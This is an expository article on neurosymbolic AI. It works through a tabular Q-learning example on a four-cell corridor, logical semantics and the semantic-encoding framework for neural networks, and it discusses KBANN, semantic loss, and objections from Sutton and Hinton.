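# Neurosymbolic integration of deep learning with logic, and the extraction of readable structure from tabular reinforcement-learning policies

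## Background: tables of decisions, neural networks and logic

Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks with symbolic representation and reasoning. Neural networks are good at finding statistical patterns in large amounts of data, but inspecting the numbers inside one reveals little about why it gave a particular answer. Logical sentences are easy to read and reason with, but someone has to write or find them first. The field therefore studies both encoding, which puts logical knowledge into a network before or during training, and extraction, which produces a symbolic description of a trained system. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) treats them as two halves of a cycle, in which knowledge extracted after one round of training can be encoded in the next.

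In reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. If the agent can meet only a few situations, its whole behaviour fits in a table with one row per situation. Such a table is an especially small case for extraction. Every number in it is visible, but the table can still be hard to understand.

### Markov decision processes

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually state a problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the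 current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The transition probabilities and rewards make up the environment model. A policy, written π, gives an action for each state.

A corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, can illustrate all of this. Cell 1 contains a key and cell 4 contains a door. The agent can move one cell left or right, and it stays where it is if it moves into an end wall. It picks up the key when it enters cell 1. Entering cell 4 with the key gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other move gives no reward.

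A state of the corridor has to record both the cell and whether the agent has the key. The cell number alone would break the Markov condition, because the reward for stepping right from cell 3 is either 10 or 0, depending on where the agent has been. Four cells with and without the key make eight combinations, but the agent cannot be in cell 1 without the key, and arriving in cell 4 with the key ends the episode. This leaves six non-terminal states: cells 1, 2 and 3 with the key, and cells 2, 3 and 4 without it.

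The aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. Kohler and colleagues write this as the expected discounted sum

J(π) = E[ R(s₀, π(s₀)) + γ R(s₁, π(s₁)) + γ² R(s₂, π(s₂)) + … ]

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In the corridor γ is 0.9. An agent that stands in cell 4 without the key needs six moves, three to the left and three back to the right. The 10 arrives with the sixth move, after five discounts, so the state is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9049. The discount matters more here than it may seem to. Without it every state would be worth 10, and so would every first move, since the agent can always fetch the key later; the values would no longer separate useful moves from wasted ones.

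### The Q-table

The value V\*(s) of a state is the expected discounted reward of acting optimally from s onwards. The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected discounted reward of taking that action once and acting optimally afterwards:

Q\*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ V\*(s′) ], with V\*(s) = max over a of Q\*(s, a)

Here s′ is the next state. A Q-table lists one of these numbers for each pair of state and action. The corridor has six states and two actions, so its Q-table has twelve entries.

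| Cell | Has the key | Q-value of left | Q-value of right | Value of the state | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | 8.1 | 10 | 10 | right |
| 2 | yes | 7.29 | 9 | 9 | right |
| 1 | yes | 7.29 | 8.1 | 8.1 | right |
| 2 | no | 7.29 | 5.9049 | 7.29 | left |
| 3 | no | 6.561 | 5.31441 | 6.561 | left |
| 4 | no | 5.9049 | 5.31441 | 5.9049 | left |

Each entry follows from the values of neighbouring states. For example, moving left from cell 2 without the key gives no reward and puts the agent in cell 1 with the key, a state whose value is 8.1, so the entry is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

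The policy takes the action with the larger number in each row of the table, which means going right with the key and left without it. Two actions in six states allow 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies, and since no row contains a tie, this is the only one that is optimal from every state. The two actions are closest in the last row, where they differ by about 0.59, so the six decisions would stay the same even if every entry in the table were off by up to 0.29.

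### Learning the table

Someone who knows the environment model can compute the Q-table by working backwards from the door. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1989, does without that knowledge. The agent starts from arbitrary entries, takes an action a in state s, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and corrects the single entry for s and a:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

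The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence. The bracket contains the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in s′ according to the current table.

Suppose that the corridor table starts with zeros, that α is 0.5, and that the agent begins in cell 2 with the key and moves right twice. The first move leaves the table unchanged, because the reward and all the entries for cell 3 are zero. The second move gives a reward of 10 and raises the entry for "cell 3, key, right" from 0 to 5. If the agent repeats the run, the first move raises the entry for "cell 2, key, right" to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, and the second raises the entry for "cell 3, key, right" to 7.5. With more experience, the reward at the door spreads back through the table until it reaches the states without the key.

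Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the entries converge to the true Q-values with probability 1 if three conditions hold. Rewards must be bounded, the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the successive learning rates for each state and action must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … meets the last condition, but a constant rate of 0.5 does not, because its squares add up to infinity. A constant rate still works in the corridor, where a given move always has the same result, but with random rewards the entries would keep fluctuating.

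Watkins and Dayan's proof turns the agent's history into a card game. Each card records one step of experience: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the learning rate α. After choosing an action, the player goes down the deck from the newest card, looking for cards that match the current state and that action. At each match, the player replays the card with probability α and otherwise keeps looking further down. Replaying a card means receiving its recorded reward and moving to its recorded next state, with only the older cards left. The bottom card gives the initial table entry as the reward. Watkins and Dayan show that the Q-table after n steps contains exactly the optimal values of the game with n cards. They then show that the game comes to resemble the real MDP as the deck grows, so the table must approach the true Q-values.

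The theorem assumes a look-up table with a separate entry for each state and action. Watkins and Dayan warn, citing Watkins's thesis, that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

### Two meanings of "tabular"

In reinforcement learning, a tabular method stores what it has learned in a table, with a separate entry for each state or each pair of state and action. Changing one entry does not change the others. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning, An Introduction* uses the term for methods suited to problems small enough for arrays or tables.

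Researchers in interpretable machine learning also use "tabular" to describe a kind of data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) call data tabular if every column is meaningful by itself, such as a patient's age or number of past strokes. They contrast this with raw data, such as images or sound, where a single pixel or bit is not useful by itself.

The corridor is tabular in both senses, since its Q-table has one row per state and the columns "cell" and "has the key" are meaningful. If a programmer numbered the six states at random and removed the columns, the Q-table would still be tabular for reinforcement learning, but a reader would have nothing to describe the states with. Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart, is tabular only in the other sense. Its states consist of four named quantities (the position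 and velocity of the cart and the angle and velocity of the pole), but these vary continuously, so no finite table can list every state.

Rudin and colleagues report that most learning algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data and that neural networks generally have no advantage there. Their claim is about prediction from meaningful columns, so it does not imply that a large Q-table has a short, readable equivalent.

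### Neural networks in place of tables

Tables grow quickly with the number of features. A corridor with n cells has only 2(n − 1) non-terminal states, but each additional yes-or-no feature can double the number of states, and thirty such features allow more than a billion. A table also doesn't generalize from one state to another. An agent that has learned the four-cell corridor has no entry for a fifth cell, even though the same policy would work there.

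A neural network stores a function instead of a list. It consists of simple units called neurons, with weighted connections between them. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, write the basic calculation as

xᵢ′ = g( Σⱼ wⱼᵢ xⱼ + bᵢ )

To compute its new value, neuron i multiplies the value xⱼ of each neuron connected to it by the connection's weight wⱼᵢ, adds the products and a constant bᵢ called the bias, and passes the total through a transfer function g. The simplest transfer function is a step, which returns 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Networks that learn by small adjustments need functions with a usable slope, such as the rectified linear function, which returns positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Neurons between the input and the output are called hidden neurons. Training adjusts the weights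 and biases a little at a time to move the outputs closer to the desired ones.

One neuron can reproduce the optimal policy for the corridor, whatever the corridor's length. Its input is 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if not, its weight is 1, its bias is −1, and its transfer function is a step. With the key, the total is 0 and the neuron outputs 1, which a programmer can interpret as "right". Without the key, the total is −1 and the output is 0, for "left". Interpreting neurons as statements in this way goes back to 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts introduced artificial neurons and, as Odense and d'Avila Garcez note, already aimed to relate them to logical operations.

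In larger problems, the network takes a description of the state as input and outputs either an action or an estimated Q-value for each action. Since many states share the same weights, experience in one state changes the outputs for others, including states the agent has never visited. This allowed reinforcement learning to work on Atari games and Go, which have too many states for a program to fill in a table row by row.

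Sharing weights has drawbacks, however. The convergence theorem for tables no longer applies, and an adjustment that improves the output for one state may worsen it for another. Generalisation is also uneven, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense list difficulty with inputs very unlike the training examples as a known weakness of neural networks. The weights of a trained network are also seldom as easy to interpret as those of the single neuron above, where a person chose both the input and its meaning. Rudin and colleagues call the policies of deep reinforcement learning "essentially impossible to understand or trust". d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe the problem as a lack of semantics, meaning that there is no stated relation between a network's internal values and facts about the world.

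### Predicates, interpretations and entailment

Logic defines precisely how symbols get their meaning. Its simplest form, propositional logic, starts from atoms, which are true-or-false statements with no internal structure. Connectives such as "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) combine them into longer sentences. An interpretation assigns true or false to every atom, and the truth of each longer sentence follows from the truth of its parts. For example, A → B is false only when A is true and B is false.

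A knowledge base is a set of sentences assumed to be true. A satisfying interpretation of the knowledge base is one that makes all of its sentences true. Logicians call this a "model", which can be confusing because the word has a different meaning in machine learning. A knowledge base entails a sentence if that sentence is true in every satisfying interpretation.

Three atoms can describe part of the corridor. Let C stand for "the agent is in cell 1", K for "the agent has the key" and R for "the policy moves right". Take a knowledge base with two sentences, C → K and K → R. Three atoms allow eight interpretations:

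| C | K | R | C → K | K → R | Satisfies both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | yes |
| true | true | false | true | false | no |
| true | false | true | false | true | no |
| true | false | false | false | true | no |
| false | true | true | true | true | yes |
| false | true | false | true | false | no |
| false | false | true | true | true | yes |
| false | false | false | true | true | yes |

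In all four satisfying interpretations, R is true whenever C is. The knowledge base therefore entails C → R, which means that the policy moves right in cell 1. It does not entail that the policy moves left without the key, because the seventh row satisfies both sentences with K false and R true. An agent that moved right without the key would walk away from it. Adding the sentence ¬K → ¬R removes this row, and the three remaining interpretations are exactly those that occur when the agent follows the optimal policy. These sentences preserve the policy's six decisions but none of the twelve numbers in the Q-table.

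In first-order logic, atoms have internal structure. Predicates apply to objects, so HasKey(s) is true or false of a particular state s, and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) make general statements possible. For example, ∀s: HasKey(s) → Right(s) covers every state. An interpretation now needs more than truth values for atoms. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe it, an interpretation consists of a domain of objects, an object for each constant in the language, a function for each function symbol and a relation for each predicate. For the corridor, the domain can be the six states, with HasKey and Right both true of the same three.

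Knowledge representation and reasoning is the subfield of artificial intelligence concerned with designing languages of this kind and programs that draw conclusions from them. Some of these languages suit sequential decisions particularly well. Linear temporal logic can express the order of events, for instance that the agent must hold the key before it reaches the door. Action languages describe each action by its preconditions and effects.

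Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, argue that traditional reinforcement learning loses such structure by listing states one by one. Their example is an agent that has learned to deliver coffee and mail to an office and is then asked to deliver coffee or mail. In logical notation the two tasks have the same parts and differ in one connective, so the agent could reuse what it knows about each delivery. A list of states and values has no such parts. Reuse of this kind requires someone to supply suitable predicates. In the corridor, "has the key" was part of the description of the states, but if the six states had only arbitrary numbers, someone would first have to discover it.

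## Why logic has been proposed as a semantics for neural networks

A formal semantics assigns a meaning to every expression of a language. Propositional logic does this with interpretations, and one definition per connective is enough to cover infinitely many sentences. Logicians also use the semantics to judge inferences. A rule of inference is sound if it never leads from true sentences to a false one, and two sentences are equivalent if they are true in the same interpretations, as K → R and ¬R → ¬K are.

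Programming languages have semantics too. A program's meaning can be the function it computes or the steps a machine takes to run it. Logic programs, which are lists of if-then rules, illustrate both. A logic program for the corridor might have three rules: C ←, K ← C and R ← K. As before, C stands for "the agent is in cell 1", K for "the agent has the key" and R for "the policy moves right". Each arrow points from a condition to a conclusion. The first rule has no condition, so C is a fact.

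d'Avila Garcez and Odense define the meaning of such a program with an operator that turns one interpretation into another. An atom is true in the new interpretation exactly when some rule concludes it from conditions that were all true in the old one. If all three atoms start out false, the first application makes C true, the second adds K and the third adds R. A fourth changes nothing. The interpretation with all three atoms true is thus a fixed point of the operator, and fixed points count as the satisfying interpretations of a logic program. A reader can work this out without knowing which machine will run the program.

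A trained neural network has a semantics in only one of these senses. Its weights and transfer functions determine the output for every input, but they do not relate the numbers they produce to facts. If a hidden neuron has the value 0.83 when the agent stands in cell 3, the network's definition does not specify what must be true of the corridor for 0.83 to be the correct value. Inputs and outputs are usually an exception, because the person who prepares the training data decides that a certain output means "right" or "cat".

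Neural networks run as ordinary computer programs, but the semantics of a language like Python specifies what a multiplication returns, not what the product represents. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) similarly argues that having words as input and output does not make language models symbolic systems in the relevant sense.

### The argument for logic

d'Avila Garcez and Odense begin with science. Neural networks now contribute to discoveries, including work that won Nobel prizes in 2024, but a correct prediction from a network too large to inspect adds little to anyone's understanding. d'Avila Garcez gives AlphaFold as an example. It predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins with high accuracy, without a description that would explain the solution.

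Logic has properties that the networks lack. People can understand a logical sentence part by part, and a general sentence applies to unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. To connect logic with networks, d'Avila Garcez and Odense assume that the datasets of interest have logical regularities, which a learner can use to generalise beyond its training examples. On this assumption, people who already know some of the regularities can encode them in the network so that it doesn't have to learn them. A network that generalises well has presumably learned some of the regularities itself, and people can try to extract them.

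Ordinary training can also be described in logical terms. Suppose a learner has seen the correct action in two of the corridor's six states, right in cell 3 with the key and left in cell 2 without it. These observations form a knowledge base. Of the 64 possible policies, 16 satisfy it, and training selects one of them. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense acknowledge, logic cannot determine which one, since nothing in the observations favours one of the 16 over another. Neural networks give similar outputs to similar inputs, so the choice depends on similarity, which the two authors call an "extra-logical" notion.

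Background knowledge narrows the choice. The sentence "the policy takes the same action in every state with the key" reduces the 16 policies to 4. d'Avila Garcez and Odense calculate the benefit under an idealised condition, namely that adding a knowledge base L′ removes the interpretations that violate it and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged:

P(M after adding L′) = P(M) / P(L′ is satisfied)

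Here M is any interpretation that satisfies L′, and both probabilities on the right refer to training without L′. If the learner was equally likely to learn any of the 16 policies, the optimal one had a probability of 1/16. Adding L′ raises it to (1/16) / (1/4) = 1/4. The authors warn that real training may not meet the condition, because an additional constraint can change the learning problem in ways that make the right answer harder to reach. They give a derivation here but no experiment.

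Encoding and extraction form the neurosymbolic cycle. People encode what they know, train the network on data, extract a symbolic description of what it has learned, reason about that description, and encode the corrected version before the next round of training. d'Avila Garcez sums this up as "learn a little, reason a little, repeat". Working with partly trained networks, or with small parts of a network, keeps each extraction manageable. He calls extraction the main bottleneck and considers it daunting for large language models, "if not impossible".

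The reasoning step is supposed to extend the knowledge beyond the data. A rule such as ∀s: HasKey(s) → Right(s), extracted from a network trained on six states, also covers a corridor of a hundred cells. d'Avila Garcez's example is the relation "greater than". A system that has learned from pictures of block towers that this relation is transitive could reuse the rule for handwritten digits, whose images don't show which digit is larger.

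He also argues that symbolic rules prevent errors from accumulating, as they do when a network repeatedly applies its own output. Logical inference adds no errors of its own, but errors in the extracted rules can still accumulate. If someone extracts the chain A → B, B → C, C → D and each rule fails in 5% of the network's cases, logic derives D from A, but A may hold and D fail in up to 15% of cases. Someone likewise has to check the extracted rule against the long corridor itself.

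### What it means for a network to encode a sentence

Researchers have linked networks to logic in many ways, and until recently each method came with its own notion of a correct link. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, propose a common definition, which depends on three things:

- An encoding map i relates each state of the network, that is, each pattern of activation, to a set of interpretations.
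- The set X∞ contains the states that matter, which are those that the network keeps returning to or approaching in the long run.
- An aggregation function, in practice union or intersection, combines the sets of interpretations for these states into one set, M(N).

The network N is a semantic encoding of a knowledge base L if M(N) is not empty, every interpretation in M(N) satisfies L, and L entails exactly those sentences that are true in every interpretation in M(N). The usual way to prove this is to show that M(N) is exactly the set of interpretations that satisfy L.

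Their first example has two neurons with step transfer functions. Each neuron has a bias of 2, a connection to itself with weight −1 and a connection to the other with weight −1.5. Both update at the same time.

| Current pattern | Total for neuron 1 | Total for neuron 2 | Next pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 01 | 0.5 | 1 | 11 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 00 |

From any starting point, the network ends up alternating between 00 and 11. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that viewers see alternately in two consistent ways.

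Let the first neuron stand for K and the second for R, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The pattern 00 represents the interpretations in which the agent has no key and does not move right, and 11 represents those in which it has the key and moves right. Together, these are exactly the interpretations that satisfy K ↔ R, "the agent has the key if and only if the policy moves right", which describes the optimal policy for the corridor. Both patterns also satisfy K → R, but the network is not a semantic encoding of K → R alone, because both patterns satisfy R → K, which K → R does not entail.

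Union is suitable here because each pattern determines the truth of both atoms. Other networks take a description of one state and return one action, so each run determines the truth of only one atom, such as Right(s) for cell 3 with the key. The run for each of the corridor's six states rules out half of the 64 possible interpretations of Right, and the intersection of the six sets of remaining interpretations contains just one.

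The single neuron that computes the policy directly from the key also encodes K ↔ R. Since the user fixes its input, its relevant states are the input-output pairs, again 00 and 11. But the two networks are not interchangeable as controllers, because the encoding describes the two-neuron network when it runs freely and does not guarantee its behavior in other uses. If the first neuron of that network is held at 0, the second settles at 1, so an agent without the key would go right. If the first is held at 1, the second alternates between 1 and 0.

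Trained networks seldom satisfy a knowledge base perfectly, so Odense and d'Avila Garcez define fidelity measures, scores between 0 and 1 that equal 1 only when every interpretation in M(N) satisfies the knowledge base. One such measure is the probability that the knowledge base is satisfied. Suppose the agent has the key in half of all cases, and the network outputs "right" 90% of the time with the key and 20% of the time without it. Then K ↔ R holds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85.

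### The triviality objection

The two-neuron network stays the same if the second neuron instead stands for "the policy moves left". Its recurring patterns are still 00 and 11, but they now encode the rule that the agent goes left if and only if it has the key. An agent following this rule would not earn the reward from any of the six states. The same weights therefore encode both the best policy for the corridor and one of the worst. Both readings assign one neuron to each atom, so requiring a one-to-one mapping would not exclude either.

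If the mapping is unrestricted, the definition is trivial. Any network that settles into a single state then encodes any knowledge base that has satisfying interpretations, because we can map the state to the set of those interpretations. d'Avila Garcez and Odense raise this problem themselves and compare it to an old dispute in the philosophy of mind.

Many philosophers and psychologists hold that thinking is a kind of computation, which a brain carries out by passing through suitable physical states. John Searle replied that, by this standard, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because a large enough wall has enough changing parts to match with the program's steps. Hilary Putnam had similarly argued that any physical system implements any automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states, if we can pair their states however we like. If every physical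 system carries out every computation, then computation cannot explain what is special about minds.

Defenders of the computational theory answer by restricting which pairings are allowed. Some require the physical states to carry information about the outside world. Others require the parts of the system to be related to each other in the same way as the parts of the computation. Still others require the computation to help the organism achieve something. d'Avila Garcez and Odense apply this last idea to neural networks, counting an encoding as meaningful if it is relevant to how well the network can learn its dataset.

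This reply works in the corridor. Suppose an engineer has connected the first neuron to a sensor for the key and the second to a motor that drives the agent right. Then "left" is a false description of the second neuron, and watching a few moves would reveal the mistake. But the connections to the sensor and the motor determine what the neurons mean, and logic contributes nothing to this. Logic determines what follows from a set of sentences once their atoms have meanings, and the atoms get those meanings from the network's connection to the data.

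No engineer has made such a connection for the hidden neurons, and the framework's encoding map depends only on "visible" neurons, typically inputs and outputs. A network can therefore have a proven semantic encoding while the internal values that made it opaque remain uninterpreted. d'Avila Garcez and Odense also concede that nobody has yet found general conditions under which a mapping is relevant to a dataset. Even when a network satisfies a sensible knowledge base, its concepts may have unintended meanings, a failure researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

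### Proved equivalences

Some results connect classes of networks with logics, regardless of each network's weights. d'Avila Garcez and Odense list three such results as equivalences, but the details in Odense and d'Avila Garcez show that they differ in strength.

The oldest of these results concerns Hopfield networks, in which each connection has the same weight in both directions, no neuron connects to itself, and neurons update one at a time. Each pattern of neuron activity has an energy, a number that no update can raise, so the network settles in a pattern where changing any single neuron would not lower the energy. Penalty logic attaches a weight to every sentence. The penalty of an interpretation is the total weight of the sentences it makes false, and the interpretations with the smallest penalty count as satisfying. A knowledge base can therefore contain conflicting evidence. Gadi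 Pinkas proved in 1995 that the energy of any Hopfield network corresponds to the penalties of some knowledge base, and that every knowledge base has a corresponding network, possibly with hidden neurons.

For example, if K ↔ R has a weight of 2, and true is 1 and false is 0, the penalty is 2K + 2R − 4KR. This is the energy of a Hopfield network with a connection of weight 4 and a bias of −2 on each neuron. Adding the sentence K with a weight of 1, as weak evidence that the agent has the key, changes the bias of K's neuron to −1.

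| Pattern (K, R) | Penalty from K ↔ R | Penalty from K | Total | Can changing one neuron lower the total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 01 | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

Only 11 has the smallest penalty, but a network that starts at 00 stays there because both neighbouring patterns have higher penalties. Its long-run behaviour then includes a pattern that does not satisfy the knowledge base. For this reason, Odense and d'Avila Garcez limit their proof to Hopfield networks that always reach the lowest energy overall, and show that every such network is a semantic encoding of a knowledge base in penalty logic. Adding randomness to the updates can in theory guarantee that a network reaches the lowest energy, but it takes too long to be practical.

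The second result is about graph neural networks, which process data made up of nodes and links. Each layer updates the numbers at a node by combining them with those of its neighbours, and one variant also includes a summary of the whole graph. Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that this variant can compute any node property that first-order logic can express with at most two variables and with quantifiers such as "there are at least three". An example is "this node is blue and at least three of its neighbours are red". As Odense and d'Avila Garcez state the result, each such formula has a network that computes it, but this does not imply that training will find the right weights or that every trained graph network has a formula of this kind.

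For transformers, the networks behind current language models, the proof translates the network into a formula. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that first-order logic with an added majority quantifier can express what a transformer computes, provided the transformer's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. The majority quantifier means that something holds at more than half of the positions in a text. For example, "most positions contain b" is true of abb and false of aab.

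This is a remarkable fact about transformers, but it doesn't explain any particular one. The formula's atoms describe which symbol occurs at which position, not what the text is about. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a short formula, and a formula that reproduced millions of weights would be no easier to read than the weights. d'Avila Garcez and Odense themselves note that proving a translation exists does not necessarily show how to carry it out.

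### How the two traditions separated

Logic was part of neural network research from the start. McCulloch and Pitts titled their 1943 paper "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity". In 1948 Alan Turing described a neural network he called a B-type machine, and in 1952 John von Neumann lectured on probabilistic logics and on building reliable systems from unreliable components. d'Avila Garcez takes these works as evidence that the founders of computer science saw no great gap between continuous networks and discrete logic.

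In d'Avila Garcez's account, the field split into symbolic AI and connectionism, the study of neural networks, after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which introduced the name "artificial intelligence". Symbolic AI had its greatest success in the 1980s with expert systems, which applied hand-written rules, and connectionism had its greatest in the 2010s with deep learning. The two communities had separate conferences and journals but still argued with each other. In 1988 John McCarthy, a founder of symbolic AI, wrote of the "propositional fixation" of neural networks, meaning their difficulty with the variables and relations of first-order logic. d'Avila Garcez accepts that this may be a real theoretical limit.

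A smaller group continued to combine the approaches. In 1994 Towell and Shavlik published a method for building rules into networks. Pinkas's theorem followed in 1995, and in 1999 d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha presented a system for both learning and logic programming. d'Avila Garcez and Luís Lamb have since called neurosymbolic AI the "third wave" of AI, after expert systems and deep learning. This history was written by people who took part in it, and d'Avila Garcez's claim that the split slowed progress is hard to test because nobody knows what a united field would have achieved.

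### Objections from Sutton, Hinton and others

The best-known objection to built-in knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first built in what they knew, and this helped for a while. Search and learning, which are general methods that could use more computing power, later overtook the systems built on that knowledge. Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are so complex that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

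d'Avila Garcez and Odense accept part of this. They agree that background knowledge is often incomplete or wrong and that the network must be free to revise it. But they point to the unreliability and the heavy data and energy needs of purely data-driven learning as reasons to keep expert knowledge in play. They add that successful networks already contain some logic in their architecture. A convolutional network, designed for images, comes close to satisfying the sentence "if a picture shows a cat, the same picture with the cat moved to one side also shows a cat". Sutton's essay mentions convolution too, as one of the few ideas that modern vision systems still build in, so the disagreement here is about how much to build in.

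Sutton's second lesson affects extraction, but his first does not, because extraction describes the result of learning without changing the learner. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist and early connectionist, states the worry behind the second lesson more exactly in a passage that Belle quotes in *On the relevance of logic for AI*. Sejnowski argues that the real world is high-dimensional and that there may be no low-dimensional model that fits it. If Sejnowski is right about a given task, the logical regularities that d'Avila Garcez and Odense assume may not exist there in any form short enough to read.

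Belle's position paper defends logic against the charge that it is too rigid. Fuzzy logic uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and can assign to "A and B" the smaller of the two degrees, so if A has degree 0.6 and B has 0.4, "A and B" has 0.4. Formulas can also describe real numbers, as in f(x) ≤ y², and compare the probabilities of other formulas. These examples refute the view that logic applies only to discrete, certain facts, but they do not address Sejnowski's objection, because a flexible language can still need an enormous number of sentences to describe a complicated world. Belle's other reply is more effective. Testing whether a network can perform deduction requires a definition of deduction, which logic provides even if the network works in a completely different way.

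Geoffrey Hinton's objection concerns how networks work. In *Deep learning*, a 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton contrasted the symbols of logic, whose only relevant property is whether they are identical to other symbols, with the large vectors of activity in a network, which can be more or less alike. They expected operations on vectors to replace the manipulation of symbols by rules.

A semantic encoding is compatible with this picture because it relates states to interpretations without implying that the network manipulates sentences, and because the framework allows a pattern across many neurons to represent a single atom. d'Avila Garcez also mentions a constructive proof that links propositional logic to a variant of the networks honoured by the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Hinton shared. However, the translation into logic loses the similarity between states. Two states that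 make the same atoms true are logically identical even if their vectors differ, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense credit similarity with making generalisation possible. A logical description may therefore capture a network's behaviour correctly but omit the reason for that behaviour in new cases.

d'Avila Garcez goes further and writes that the strategy of relying on scale has failed. One of his main pieces of evidence is a 2024 study in which changes of names in a problem affected how well language models reasoned. Language models have improved considerably since then, so the study cannot support such a general verdict.

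### Is logic necessary or only useful?

d'Avila Garcez and Odense claim in their abstract that logic offers an "adequate" framework, and their argument supports no more than that. To establish a need, they would have to show that other ways of relating a network's values to facts must fail. Probability distributions, causal diagrams and ordinary programs can all do this to some extent, and d'Avila Garcez himself lists graphs and computer programs among the things that people can extract from networks. The argument also depends on the assumption that the data have logical regularities, and the authors offer no way to test this before training.

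The evidence that logic is useful is better. Belle reports that in almost all of the recent studies he discusses, training a network with an explicit logical constraint worked much better than leaving it to learn the constraint from data, and required fewer examples.

Guaranteeing something for every case requires logic or a formal language much like it. For example, in a corridor of n cells, an agent that has the key and follows the rule K → R reaches the door in at most n − 1 moves. A short proof establishes this for every n, whereas a Q-table covers one corridor at a time. Someone must still supply the predicate "has the key" for both the rule and the proof.

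## Putting logical knowledge into a learned system

An engineer may already know part of the solution to a problem, such as the rule "with the key, go right". The engineer can set a network's weights so that it follows the rule before training starts, penalise the network during training for breaking the rule, run a logic program on the network's outputs, or build the network from units that behave like logical connectives. These methods offer different guarantees about the trained system and have different drawbacks.

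### Setting the weights by hand

d'Avila Garcez and Odense call this approach strong encoding. Its best-known example is KBANN, short for "knowledge-based artificial neural networks", the method that Towell and Shavlik published in 1994. KBANN turns if-then rules into neurons. Take the rule "if the agent has the key and stands in cell 3, moving right opens the door". The neuron for the conclusion receives one input per condition, with a weight of 4 on each and a bias of −6. Its total is 2 if both conditions hold, −2 if only one does and −6 if neither does. The transfer function is the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the outputs are 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. KBANN then adds further connections with small random weights, which leave room for conditions that the rules omit, and trains the whole network on data.

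A short proof shows that the network implements the rules before training, but training can undo this. If training moves the bias from −6 to −3, a single true condition brings the total to 1 and the output to 0.73, so the "and" becomes an "or". d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that the knowledge may disappear altogether, and that no theorem guarantees that training will preserve it, even when it is useful. The successor that d'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha presented in 1999 feeds the outputs back into the inputs so that repeated passes carry out a chain of rules, but further training can change its weights in the same way. The method adds almost no computation to training. Most of the extra effort goes into writing rules whose conditions match the network's inputs.

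### Penalising broken rules during training

Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. A soft encoding adds a term to the loss that penalizes broken rules, so training also maintains the knowledge. When the rules and the data conflict, training can result in a compromise between them.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derive such a term from probability. Suppose a controller for the corridor has one output for "left" and one for "right", and exactly one of them should be true. The network assigns "left" a probability of 0.8 and "right" a probability of 0.3, and the method treats the two as independent. The constraint has two satisfying interpretations:

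- "left" only, with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56
- "right" only, with probability (1 − 0.8) × 0.3 = 0.06

The constraint therefore holds with probability 0.62, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.62 = 0.478. In general, the semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all satisfying interpretations, up to a constant factor. It is zero when the outputs are certain and satisfy the constraint.

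The slope of this function determines what the network learns. Raising the probability of "left" increases the 0.62 at a rate of 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, while raising the probability of "right" changes it at a rate of 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. Training therefore pushes "left" towards 1 and "right" towards 0. It would do so even if "right" were the correct action, because the constraint only requires the network to choose one action. The network needs labelled examples to learn which action is correct.

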